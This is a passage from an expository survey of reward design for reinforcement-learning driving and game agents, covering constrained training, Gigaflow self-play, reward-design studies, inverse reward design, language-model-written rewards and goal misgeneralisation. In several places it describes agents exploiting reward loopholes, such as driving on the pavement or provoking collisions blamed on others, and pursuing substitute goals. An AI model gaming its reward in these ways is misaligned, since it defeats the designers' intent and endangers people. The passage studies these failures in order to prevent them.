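Roy and colleagues replace the weights with limits and adjust one multiplier per requirement automatically during training. Limits can also be hard to choose. In an earlier study, another group first had to train an agent without constraints to find out what a normal cost was. Roy and colleagues avoid this step by using only costs of 0 or 1, so the average cost is the share of time steps on which the agent breaks the rule. A designer can judge a limit such as "on lava at most 1% of the time" without running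 anything.

A limit on the share of time steps suits lava better than crashes. A car that crashes on one trip in 100, with 100 steps per trip, crashes on one step in 10,000. If it drives at half the speed, each trip takes 200 steps, so its crash rate per step halves even if it crashes on just as many trips. A crash limit should therefore be set per trip or per kilometre.

### Rare risks in city traffic

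Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, applied a constraint to city traffic, where dangerous moments are rare. They rebuilt 1,300 of Waymo's recorded scenes in MetaDrive for training and kept another 75 for testing. Besides rewards for speed and progress and a penalty for jerky motion, their car receives one of these rewards at the end of an episode:

| Ending | Reward |
|---|---|
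| Arrival | 25 |
| Collision with a vehicle | −10 |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | −15 |
| Leaving the road | −15 |

With these numbers, hitting a pedestrian is penalised no more than running onto the verge, and hitting another car carries the smallest penalty of any failure. To protect people, Li and Okhrin add a separate cost based on risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm.

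The harm to each party grows with the change in speed that the impact would cause. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the formula gives a change of 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car. The pedestrian therefore counts for more without any extra weighting. In the version that Li and Okhrin call ethical, the cost adds together the average risk to everyone, the differences between people's risks and the worst possible harm, however unlikely. The last term partly addresses the problem of averages. A selfish version counts only the risk to the car itself.

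The cost was close to zero at most steps but occasionally spiked. Li and Okhrin's algorithm, like DQN, learns from random samples of past steps, and these samples seldom include a spike. They therefore made it sample a step more often if its estimates of reward or cost had been badly wrong there. The table gives the average risk to other road users in the test scenes for cars trained with the ethical cost.

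| Training method | Limit 1.0 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint, with rare steps sampled more often | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.071 |
| The same, with ordinary sampling | 0.134 | 0.139 | 0.165 |
| Rare steps sampled more often, but no memory in the network | 0.166 | 0.145 | 0.213 |

A car trained without the cost scored 0.398. A car with the cost as a fixed penalty in its reward scored 0.158, in the same range as the constrained car with ordinary sampling, so the constraint seems to have achieved little by itself. Only the full method reduced the risk each time the limit became stricter, and only it met the limit of 1.0 in training.

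The differences are less certain than they look, because the spread within each result is about as large as the result (0.071 ± 0.074 for the best). Li and Okhrin also tested only one version of the fixed penalty for each kind of cost, and a heavier penalty might have done better. All these figures are estimates of risk, not counts of collisions.

In one test scene, a cyclist rode ahead of the car on a narrow road with queuing traffic in the other lane. The car trained without the cost tried to squeeze past, as did the constrained cars that lacked the special sampling or the memory. The car trained with the full method stayed behind the cyclist.

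Li and Okhrin also suggest that protecting others protects the car's own passengers. The ethical car faced less risk than the selfish one under the two stricter limits (0.029 against 0.041 at the strictest), but more under the loosest (0.031 against 0.025).

### Showing the weights to the driver

When a constraint limits crashes, a designer who changes the limit has to retrain the policy. Reward conditioning avoids this. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws random reward weights for each car, and the policy receives its car's weights as part of its input.

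Suppose running a red light saves time worth 3 points, and each car's penalty for it is drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. If the cars can't observe their penalties, every car does best to wait, because the average penalty is 5. If they can, cars with a penalty below 3 do best to run the light, and the rest do best to wait. A single network that takes the penalty as an input learns both behaviours, and after training, an engineer who wants a law-abiding car sets that input to 10.

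A designer can then test a new set of weights by running the trained agent with them, without retraining it. The designer could also try many settings and keep the ones that meet a crash limit, as long as the range used in training includes some that do.

Randomizing the reward weights also varies the traffic in self-play. A car meets both timid and reckless drivers, whereas cars with identical weights would all behave alike. Because it can't observe the other drivers' weights, it has to cope with either kind.

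### Gigaflow

The largest published test of this idea is Gigaflow, a simulator and training system from Apple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used it to train a single driver without any recordings of human driving. The reward has these parts, each with a random weight:

- a reward for reaching the goal, often by way of intermediate waypoints
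- a penalty for collisions
- terms for driving in the middle of the lane and in its direction
- penalties for running red lights and stop signs
- penalties for exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk

The policy also receives the agent's size and handling, so the same network controls cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Most of the resulting drivers behave normally, but some tend to run red lights and a few drive against the traffic.

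Gigaflow runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on eight maps that it stretches and mirrors at random. One training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million km, the run costs under $8,000. The network is small, with six million parameters, and is trained with PPO. Most driving is uneventful, so the system discards steps whose outcome was almost exactly as expected, which can be up to 80% of those recorded. Like Li and Okhrin's sampling, this focuses training on unusual moments.

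Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the driver after different amounts of training at a blockage where several lanes have to merge into one. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided each other but couldn't merge across several lanes. Every car got through reliably only after 100 billion steps, and some harder manoeuvres took a trillion.

The finished driver beat the best specialised systems of the time on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, although it had never trained on nuPlan's or Waymo's data. On nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car and two to other drivers who ran red lights. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, of which they judged only five to be both avoidable and the driver's fault.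 The developers were judging their own system, but they published videos of the incidents for others to check.

In a longer test, where the driver shared the road only with copies of itself, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison favours Gigaflow because the developers reduced the random disturbances for this test and gave every car reward weights that put safety first, whereas real drivers share the road with people who have other priorities. All the tests took place in simulation, and the driver received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of working them out from camera images.

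Several groups built on the method in 2026. *Pictura* also draws new values for most reward weights in each episode, but gives every car a rendered view from its own position. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* also trains from simplified images. Sisask and colleagues in Tartu confirmed that changing the weights changes the driving as intended, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*.

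### Unfamiliar traffic

Self-play without varied reward weights can produce a driving policy that does well only among copies of itself. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a benchmark that researchers in Freiburg and at Bosch released in May 2026, tested two policies with fixed weights, one trained on a simple reward and the other on a complex one. The simple reward gives 1 point for reaching the goal and deducts 0.5 for leaving the road. For a collision, it deducts 0.5 points plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed. The complex reward raises the off-road penalty and the fixed part of the collision penalty to 3, and adds terms for comfort, lane position, heading and speed.

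The researchers then placed the trained car among other kinds of drivers, in 1,000 Waymo scenes that they had selected for their difficult interactions. These are the results for the simple reward:

| Surrounding traffic | Collisions caused by the car | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Aggressive drivers | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| Normal drivers | 3.4% | 88.8% |
| Rule-based car-following model | 4.0% | 80.2% |
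| Network that imitates human drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Cautious drivers | 5.9% | 76.0% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% | 63.7% |

The car did almost as well among aggressive drivers as among its own copies, but caused over six times as many collisions among cautious ones. This is probably because its copies, which also had low collision penalties, drove assertively, so it had little practice with drivers who hesitate. The last row is a partly unfair test because replayed cars can't react.

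Over 100 billion steps of training, the collision rate among copies stayed close to zero, while the rate among rule-based cars remained about ten times as high and showed no steady improvement. Adding more terms to the reward didn't help, as the complex reward produced the same pattern with an even wider gap.

The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers in the table are a single network trained with reward conditioning. The aggressive setting has a fixed collision penalty of 0.2, and the other two have 3. When each style drove the test car, the aggressive one reached the most goals and had the most collisions. The cautious one collided slightly more often than the normal one, apparently because hesitating in dense traffic is also dangerous. Setting every safety weight to its maximum may therefore not produce the safest car.

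The benchmark paper predicts that reward conditioning will narrow the gap in unfamiliar traffic and cites Gigaflow as evidence. Its own experiment doesn't test this, since both policies that failed had fixed weights. Gigaflow also trained for about ten times as many steps and added noise and altered maps, any of which may have contributed to its success. The benchmark paper also mentions as drawbacks that the training is enormous and that the designer still has to choose the ranges from which the weights are drawn.

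One proposed alternative is less demanding and keeps the reward simple. A rule-based planner drives as long as it can find an acceptable path. When all 15 of its proposed paths would crash, leave the road or make no progress, the system simulates the trained policy's eight most likely actions for one second each and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. Among rule-based cars, this reduced the share of scenes in which the car caused a collision from 4.0% to 0.5%, but the share in which it reached its goal also fell, from 80.2% to 66.7%. Among replayed human drivers, it still caused a collision in 14.6% of scenes.

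## How reward functions are written, checked and learned

Most designers find their reward function by trial and error. They write a weighted sum of terms, train an agent, watch it drive, change the weights and train again. The teams behind eight driving papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had worked this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

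Trial and error catches obvious failures, because a designer who sees the car driving in circles will change the reward. But it also fits the reward to one algorithm and to the length of the test runs. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they watched while tuning, which gives it time to find loopholes nobody has seen. They accept trial and error for tuning a shaping reward kept separate from the true reward, and for cases where watching the agent changes the designer's mind about which outcomes matter.

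### Thirty designers and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design a reward for a small task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls in between. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

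The participants came from four American research universities. Most were PhD students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or taken an in-depth course on it. They had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. 97% added shaping to the reward, although the available algorithms could have learned from the score alone, which was 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise.

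When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards had a best policy that also achieved the best score, compared with 47% when the food and water were in opposite corners.

The main cause was that participants rated how good each state seemed and forgot that rewards add up over time. One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 per step but scores nothing on the actual task.

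A rough calculation shows why. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, and the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty. It earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points on the way and about 10 points while it eats, then loses 9 points on the thirsty walk back. That makes about 3.7 points in 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step. A reward that gives a car points for good lane position while it is parked has the same fault.

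Booth and colleagues also tested for overfitting. They retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as having overfitted if, with at least one algorithm, a discarded reward beat the final choice by more than 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes. Of the 22 participants they could test, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One participant had discarded a reward that reached 138,092 fed steps with a variant of DQN and chosen one that reached 1,031.

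The 68% figure warrants some caution because the threshold amounts to four steps per 200-step episode, and losing with any one of the three algorithms was enough to count. The test also replaced the participants' own algorithms and settings with standard ones. It therefore shows that many final choices worked badly under the standard setup, but not that they had worked well under the participants' own.

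The ranking of reward functions can change with the discount factor and the learning algorithm. In an experiment without participants, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' total score during training, once with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For 107 rewards written by participants, the correlation was −0.04 between PPO and the DQN variant, and 0.25 between PPO and A2C, a closely related algorithm.

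These findings all come from one small grid world, but Jaeger and colleagues saw something similar in CARLA. They compared two rewards, and which one worked better depended on the mini-batch size.

### Eight checks on one reward

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that a designer can make on a reward function. The 2017 CARLA reward makes a good example:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

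Each Δ is the change since the previous step. The letters stand for distance along the route in metres (d), speed in km/h (v), collision damage from 0 to 1 (c), and the shares of the car that overlap the pavement (s) and the opposing lane (o).

| Check | Question | Result for this reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does a term reward a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same? | Yes, the opposing-lane term |
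| 2. Order of preference | Does the reward rank two drives as people would? | No, crashing halfway beats staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | At what crash rate do driving and parking tie? | At none, since even a certain crash beats parking |
| 4. Loopholes | Does the reward encourage an undesirable habit? | Yes, driving on the pavement |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Does the reward leave out something that matters? | Yes, including red lights and comfort |
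| 6. Redundant terms | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Partly, since distance and speed overlap |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designers tune the reward to improve the agent's performance? | Yes |
| 8. Incomplete description | Does the publication leave out part of the problem? | Yes, the length of a time step |

A reward that fails any of the first five checks has a flaw, while failing any of the last three is a warning. Of the 19 papers in the survey, 13 clearly used shaping, including this one, and four clearly did not.

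Knox and colleagues recommend comparing the returns of the same drive with and without a suspicious behaviour to look for a loophole. Suppose the car mounts the pavement, drives along it for 100 metres and returns to the road. It loses 2 points on the way up and regains them on the way down, because the formula scores changes in overlap with the pavement. Without discounting, the detour has no net penalty. If it also lets the car pass a queue and cover 50 more metres before time runs out, the car gains 50 points. Penalising every time step on the pavement would close this loophole.

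The speed term has a similar fault. Its total depends only on the car's final speed, so braking from 60 to 20 km/h before an unavoidable crash loses 2 points, while the reduction in damage can save at most 0.00002 points.

The last check is hard to pass. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. They had to ask for the discount factor used with the 2017 CARLA reward, and the paper's first author could say only that it was probably 0.99.

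A reward function could pass all eight checks and still be poor. Knox and colleagues found no established method for measuring how well a reward function reflects the interests of the people it affects.

### Stopping halfway or cancelling half the trips

Even a term that measures a real outcome can be hard to write. Knox and colleagues consider a reward for the share of the route completed, which adds up to 1 for a full trip. In their example, one car always stops halfway, while another completes half of its trips and never starts the rest. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second car. CaRL's reward also gives both cars the same average, 50 points out of 100, if neither incurs a penalty.

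A reward for arrival alone would distinguish the two cars, giving the first 0 and the second an average of 0.5. But it would treat a passenger dropped 100 metres from the door the same as one left halfway. Knox and colleagues suspect that the worst places to be dropped are far from both the start and the destination. For example, a designer could score staying at home as 0, arriving as 1 and being stranded halfway as −0.5. The right scores also depend on the purpose of the trip. A passenger going to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or just want a snack, and the car usually can't know which.

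### Pricing every outcome in money

Terms such as distance, comfort and damage come in different units, which is one reason designers end up guessing the weights. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money, so that the reward would be the expected change in net profit for everyone affected by the drive. For outcomes without a market price, the designer would estimate what people are willing to pay.

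Suppose a passenger's time is worth $18 an hour and a minor collision does $1,500 of damage. Waiting three seconds at a junction then costs 1.5 cents, so going immediately is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of the collision. For a death, valued at $11.6 million as before, the added risk must be below about 1 in 770 million. Under Isele's junction reward, saving the same three seconds was worth a crash risk of up to 1.4%.

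Other outcomes are harder to price. A traffic offence may lead to a fine, but also to time in court or prison, and it takes up police time. Repairs may be counted twice, once as vehicle wear and once as part of the collision penalty. A car that brakes late can frighten its passengers even if they were never in danger. Knox and colleagues suggest that whether passengers use the service again may measure this better than a survey. When they wrote, they knew of no driving system that had used money as its objective.

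### The written reward as evidence

Many participants in Booth and colleagues' study wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and failed in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, proposes that an agent allow for such errors by treating the written reward as evidence about the intended one. The agent then remains uncertain about the intended reward in situations the designer may not have considered. For example, a designer who was thinking of clean roads might write a reward that makes the car drive too fast on snow.

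The method assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the intended reward. In symbols,

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × G),

where G is the return, under the intended reward, of an agent that follows the written reward in training. A larger β means that designers choose more reliably. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible intended reward.

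Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a grid with dirt, grass, lava and a target. The designer wants a robot to reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava, but the training map contains no lava.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot loses 1 point for every move. On the training map, the direct route takes six moves, two of them over grass, while a detour over dirt takes ten. The designer can write a reward that also penalizes grass, which makes the robot take the detour, or one that doesn't.

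| Intended cost of a grass cell | Return of the detour | Return of the direct route | Chance that the designer charges for grass (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10 | −16 | 95% |
| 0 | −10 | −6 | 12% |

The designer did penalise grass. If the robot initially considered both intentions equally likely, it now assigns a probability of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12) = 89% that the designer wants it to avoid grass. It learns nothing about lava, because the value given to lava in the written reward made no difference on the training map.

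On the test map, lava replaces the two grass cells on the direct route. The written reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally scores the direct route −6 and the detour −10, and drives through the lava. Suppose a robot that uses inverse reward design considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely as the intended value of a lava cell. The direct route is then worth −26, −6 or +14, which averages −6, so a robot that maximises the average still crosses the lava. A robot that compares the worst cases, −26 for the direct route and −10 for the detour, takes the detour.

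The robot must therefore be cautious as well as uncertain to avoid the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine their method with risk-averse planning. In their experiments, the robot avoided lava even when it had no lava detector and had to work from raw observations.

But a robot that plans for the worst case will also avoid harmless unfamiliar ground, such as a road surface in a new colour. If every route crosses something unfamiliar, it may not move at all.

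A designer can reduce the uncertainty by considering more environments. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate reward for each environment and inferred a common reward from them. They tested this with users in a grid world and on a motion-planning task for a robot arm.

### Learning a reward from drives and comparisons

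Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which recorded human drives score better than the alternatives. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* contrasts it with inverse reward design, which starts from a reward that someone has written rather than from human behaviour.

Suppose drivers behind a cyclist can either squeeze past or wait three seconds for more room. A common model makes an option more likely the higher its return G:

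P(wait) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(pass) − G(wait)))

If each second of delay subtracts 1 point, waiting returns −3. If the recorded drivers waited 88% of the time, the two returns must differ by 2, so squeezing past returns −5. The algorithm thus infers the 5-point penalty from the recorded driving, without a designer having to set it.

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few crashes, so they provide little information about how large a crash penalty should be. They may also fit a reward equally well with or without potential-based shaping, because adding this shaping doesn't change how the reward ranks policies. Part of the reward therefore remains undetermined.

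A reward function can also be learned from comparisons. People watch two clips and choose the better one, and the same formula predicts their choice from the returns of the clips. If the reward function gives clip A 4 points and clip B 3, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward function so that the formula assigns a higher probability to the choices people made. The clips can come from a simulator, so they can include crashes, and people can judge manoeuvres they couldn't perform themselves.

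Both methods traditionally learn only the weights of terms that a designer has already chosen, so the reward still omits any outcome the designer forgot. A neural network can learn its own terms, but a designer can't read them the way they can read a written formula.

### Judging a learned reward

Designers can't compare a learned driving reward with the true one, because no true reward is known, and Knox and colleagues consider it unacceptable to trust the result blindly. Their checks offer a partial test, because a designer can calculate what a learned reward gives a car that crashes halfway through a trip and one that stays parked. They say all their checks apply to learned rewards except the one for trial-and-error design, although a learned reward can also overfit.

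Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024), in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show that a learned reward can have a low error on recorded data and still produce a policy that performs far worse than the best one. This happens mainly because training the policy changes which situations the agent encounters.

For example, suppose one clip in 10,000 shows a car on the pavement, and the learned reward overvalues those clips by 50 points but is exactly right about all the others. Its average error is only 0.005 points. But an agent trained on this reward may learn to drive on the pavement all the time, and the average error would then be 50 points per clip. Fluri and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees a good policy, but in this example 0.005 would be too high.

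### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as program code. AutoReward and REVOLVE, both from 2024, did this for driving agents, but relied heavily on people to evaluate each trained agent. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, replaced most of that work with a second model that compares the agents. Their test was the racing game Gran Turismo 7, and their instruction to the system was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Each round of the search has five steps:

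1. GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of simpler terms.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with earlier judgements about recorded drives.
3. Each of the five trains an agent for a fifth of the usual time.
4. GPT-4.1 compares the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and a ranking formula picks the best.
5. A person watches the best agent and writes comments, which go into the next prompt together with its reward function.

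After four rounds, Ma and colleagues trained new agents at full length on the final reward. They compared these agents with GT Sophy, a Sony agent that has a hand-built reward and can beat top human players. In each test race, the agent started last behind 19 cars controlled by the game. It was counted as finishing last if it spent more time off the track or in contact with other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. Ma and colleagues ran each version of the search ten times.

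| Version of the search | Runs that stayed within the limits | Runs that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full search with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full search, with comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The best agent from the full search finished an average of 243 metres behind the leader, compared with 318 for GT Sophy and 549 for an experienced human player. It came from the best of ten runs, seven of which did not beat GT Sophy. Without the human comments, which all came from one member of the team, most runs produced agents that broke the limits.

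### How good the judge was

Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to compare some of the same pairs of agents. The people agreed with each other 79% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% agreement. GPT-4.1's agreement with the people was 71% when it had only the driving data and 63% when it had only the video, so it relied mostly on the driving data. Newer models may interpret video better.

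The filter was less useful. It scores a reward function as agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of judgements, so a function that agrees with eight of ten judgements scores 0.6. These scores predicted which agents the judge would prefer only after about 100 judgements, but the search collected ten per round, so at most 30 were available when the filter was last used. The advantage over writing one reward per round therefore probably came from training five agents and picking the best.

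### GT Sophy's reward and the generated ones

GT Sophy's reward has a term for progress along the track and another for gaining or losing places. It also has penalties for leaving the track, hitting walls, steering abruptly and changing steering direction too often. Two further penalties cover collisions between cars. One applies when GT Sophy is judged to be at fault. It grows with the square of the difference between the two cars' velocities, so the penalty for running into a car that is 10 metres per second slower is 25 times as large as for one that is 2 metres per second slower. The other is a fixed penalty for any contact, whoever caused it.

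Combining a collision penalty that ignores fault with one that depends on it plausibly avoids two problems. If the whole penalty ignored fault, the agent would lose as much reward when another car hit it as when it caused the collision, and might learn to avoid close racing. If the agent were penalised only when at fault, it could learn to provoke collisions that count as the other driver's fault under the rule.

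All 200 generated rewards that Ma and colleagues analysed had terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track. None of the ten most common kinds of term was specifically about fault, although some collision terms may have taken it into account. About 55% of the rewards had a term for staying near the centre of the track, the kind of shaping that kept Jaritz and colleagues' rally cars from cutting corners. Since the rewards are readable code, a designer can find such a term and remove it. That is harder with DriveVLM-RL, the 2026 driving system described earlier, because a model's judgement of each scene feeds directly into the reward.

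The generated rewards differed mainly in their weights. Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights of two unsuccessful rewards until both correlated almost perfectly with the most successful one. Retraining with the adjusted rewards improved the agents' race positions in both cases, but in one the agent also collided more. So even a very high correlation between two rewards doesn't guarantee equally safe driving.

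Full training takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so the 20 shorter training runs in a search take about 40 days of machine time before the final training begins. The search is still trial and error, with language models doing much of the designer's work. It selects rewards after short training runs with one algorithm, on one track and in one car, so the winning reward could be overfitted in the way that Booth and colleagues describe. Ma and colleagues trained the final agents for five times as long, and all ten runs of the full search stayed within the limits, but they did not test the rewards with another algorithm or on another track.

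## What a trained agent has learned to pursue

A car trained with a reward function that ranks every drive correctly can still learn to head for the wrong place. Suppose every training route ends at a car park on the eastern edge of town, and reaching the end of the route earns 100 points. A car that follows its route and a car that always drives east earn the same return. The car that follows its route would earn more on a route that ended in the west, but training includes no such route.

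Knox and colleagues' checks test whether a reward function ranks behaviour correctly. They can't show what the trained network will pursue once conditions change, because that also depends on the training routes, the network and the learning algorithm. The car in this example would show goal misgeneralisation if it drove skilfully to the eastern edge of town with a passenger bound for the west. Unlike a car that hacks its reward, it would score badly on its training reward. A car that had lost its driving skill would instead weave across the road or stop at the first unfamiliar junction.

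### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced this failure in a simple video game called CoinRun, as reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A character starts at the left edge of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and ends the episode, and nothing else earns reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves.

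For the test, the researchers moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Since a character that runs right will sometimes touch the coin by accident, the researchers calculated how often it would miss an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the visible coin less often than that, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat.

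Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it far less often, and more variation reduced the misses further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, although it had never seen one outside that area in training.

### Mazes, colours and keys

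In a second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained mice with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner, from 1 to 16 cells wide. A larger region improved the results, but the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, the 2% of coins placed at random could be anywhere in the level, whereas a larger corner region still leaves most of the maze without cheese.

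In another version, the mouse was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designer wanted lines, which the training reward doesn't specify. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same result in simpler mazes. Even an agent that moved at random usually reached one of the objects in those mazes before time ran out, so a single arrival is weak evidence of what an agent prefers.

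In the third game, each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key led to a reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of which were useless, before opening the last chest.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralisation occurs only if training is varied enough to teach robust skills and if some substitute goal matches the reward during training but not afterwards. They expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback, as collecting keys does compared with opening chests.

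The researchers also propose a way to distinguish an agent skilfully pursuing the wrong goal from a confused one. The method compares two explanations of a path: an agent heading for some goal, or a device with fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. On a 20 by 20 grid, it assigned a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random. The researchers scripted these paths themselves, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

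### A policy and a value estimate that disagree

PPO uses a value function to train its policy. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent's value function depended on the coin. They compared its estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

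The researchers then let the character pass through the end wall. The estimated value was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the value function would have stopped there. Instead, the policy kept moving the character right, through the wall, all 114 times it got that far. Although the reward was for the coin, the value function had learned to assign a high value to the wall, and the policy had learned to go right.

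A low value estimate just before a crash doesn't prove that a driving agent's policy will avoid the crash in unfamiliar conditions, so engineers have to test the policy itself.

### Inside a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of the maze networks, with 3.5 million parameters. During its training, the cheese was somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 cells. They ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged. It reached the cheese in 71% of them, so it had not simply learned to pursue the corner instead of the cheese.

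Whether the mouse went to the cheese depended on the maze. A statistical model with three distances as inputs predicted the outcome correctly in 82% of mazes, compared with 71% for always guessing that the mouse would go to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the walking distance, so cheese that was close but behind a wall still attracted the mouse.

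About halfway through, the network computes 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 grids with high values at the position of the cheese. To check that these grids affected the mouse's choices, they replaced the grids' values with those from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. It changed in 11% of cases even when the cheese was in the same place, so the grids also carry some other information.

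The researchers could then redirect the mouse without retraining it. They set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a chosen position, and the mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for positions near the path to the top right corner. The average probability of each step along the direct path to the target was 0.65 when they edited one grid and 0.70 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked even better, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too.

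The researchers also recorded the agent's activations with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was running. This made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding the difference had no effect. Adding a similar adjustment for the corner drew the mouse towards it, but subtracting that adjustment did not drive the mouse away. Combining the two adjustments that worked produced both effects.

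These results fit a network with several partly separate tendencies better than one with a single goal. A driving network might follow its route in some conditions and the car in front in others. If so, a few test drives could easily miss one of its tendencies.

### Whether agents seek reward

Alex Turner, who supervised the maze-network study, had argued a year earlier that designers should expect such gaps. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He thinks reinforcement learning generally does not produce such agents, though many people assume it does.

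His argument starts from the way a reward changes a network's weights during training, making the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot is processing images of rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later discovers the button, its training will not have strengthened any tendency to press it.

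Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for going to red objects. He adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people mostly pursue other things, such as food and friendship.

Some algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return if the agent tries every action in every situation. A real robot can't meet that condition, because trying every action would soon destroy it.

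Turner also concludes that designers should treat reward as a training schedule, not as a measure of how good an outcome is. This seems to conflict with Knox and colleagues, who want the true reward to rank outcomes as people would. Designers still need such a ranking to compare trained cars, whatever those cars have learned to pursue. PPO also updates a policy towards higher return, so a reward that ranks outcomes wrongly pushes training in the wrong direction.

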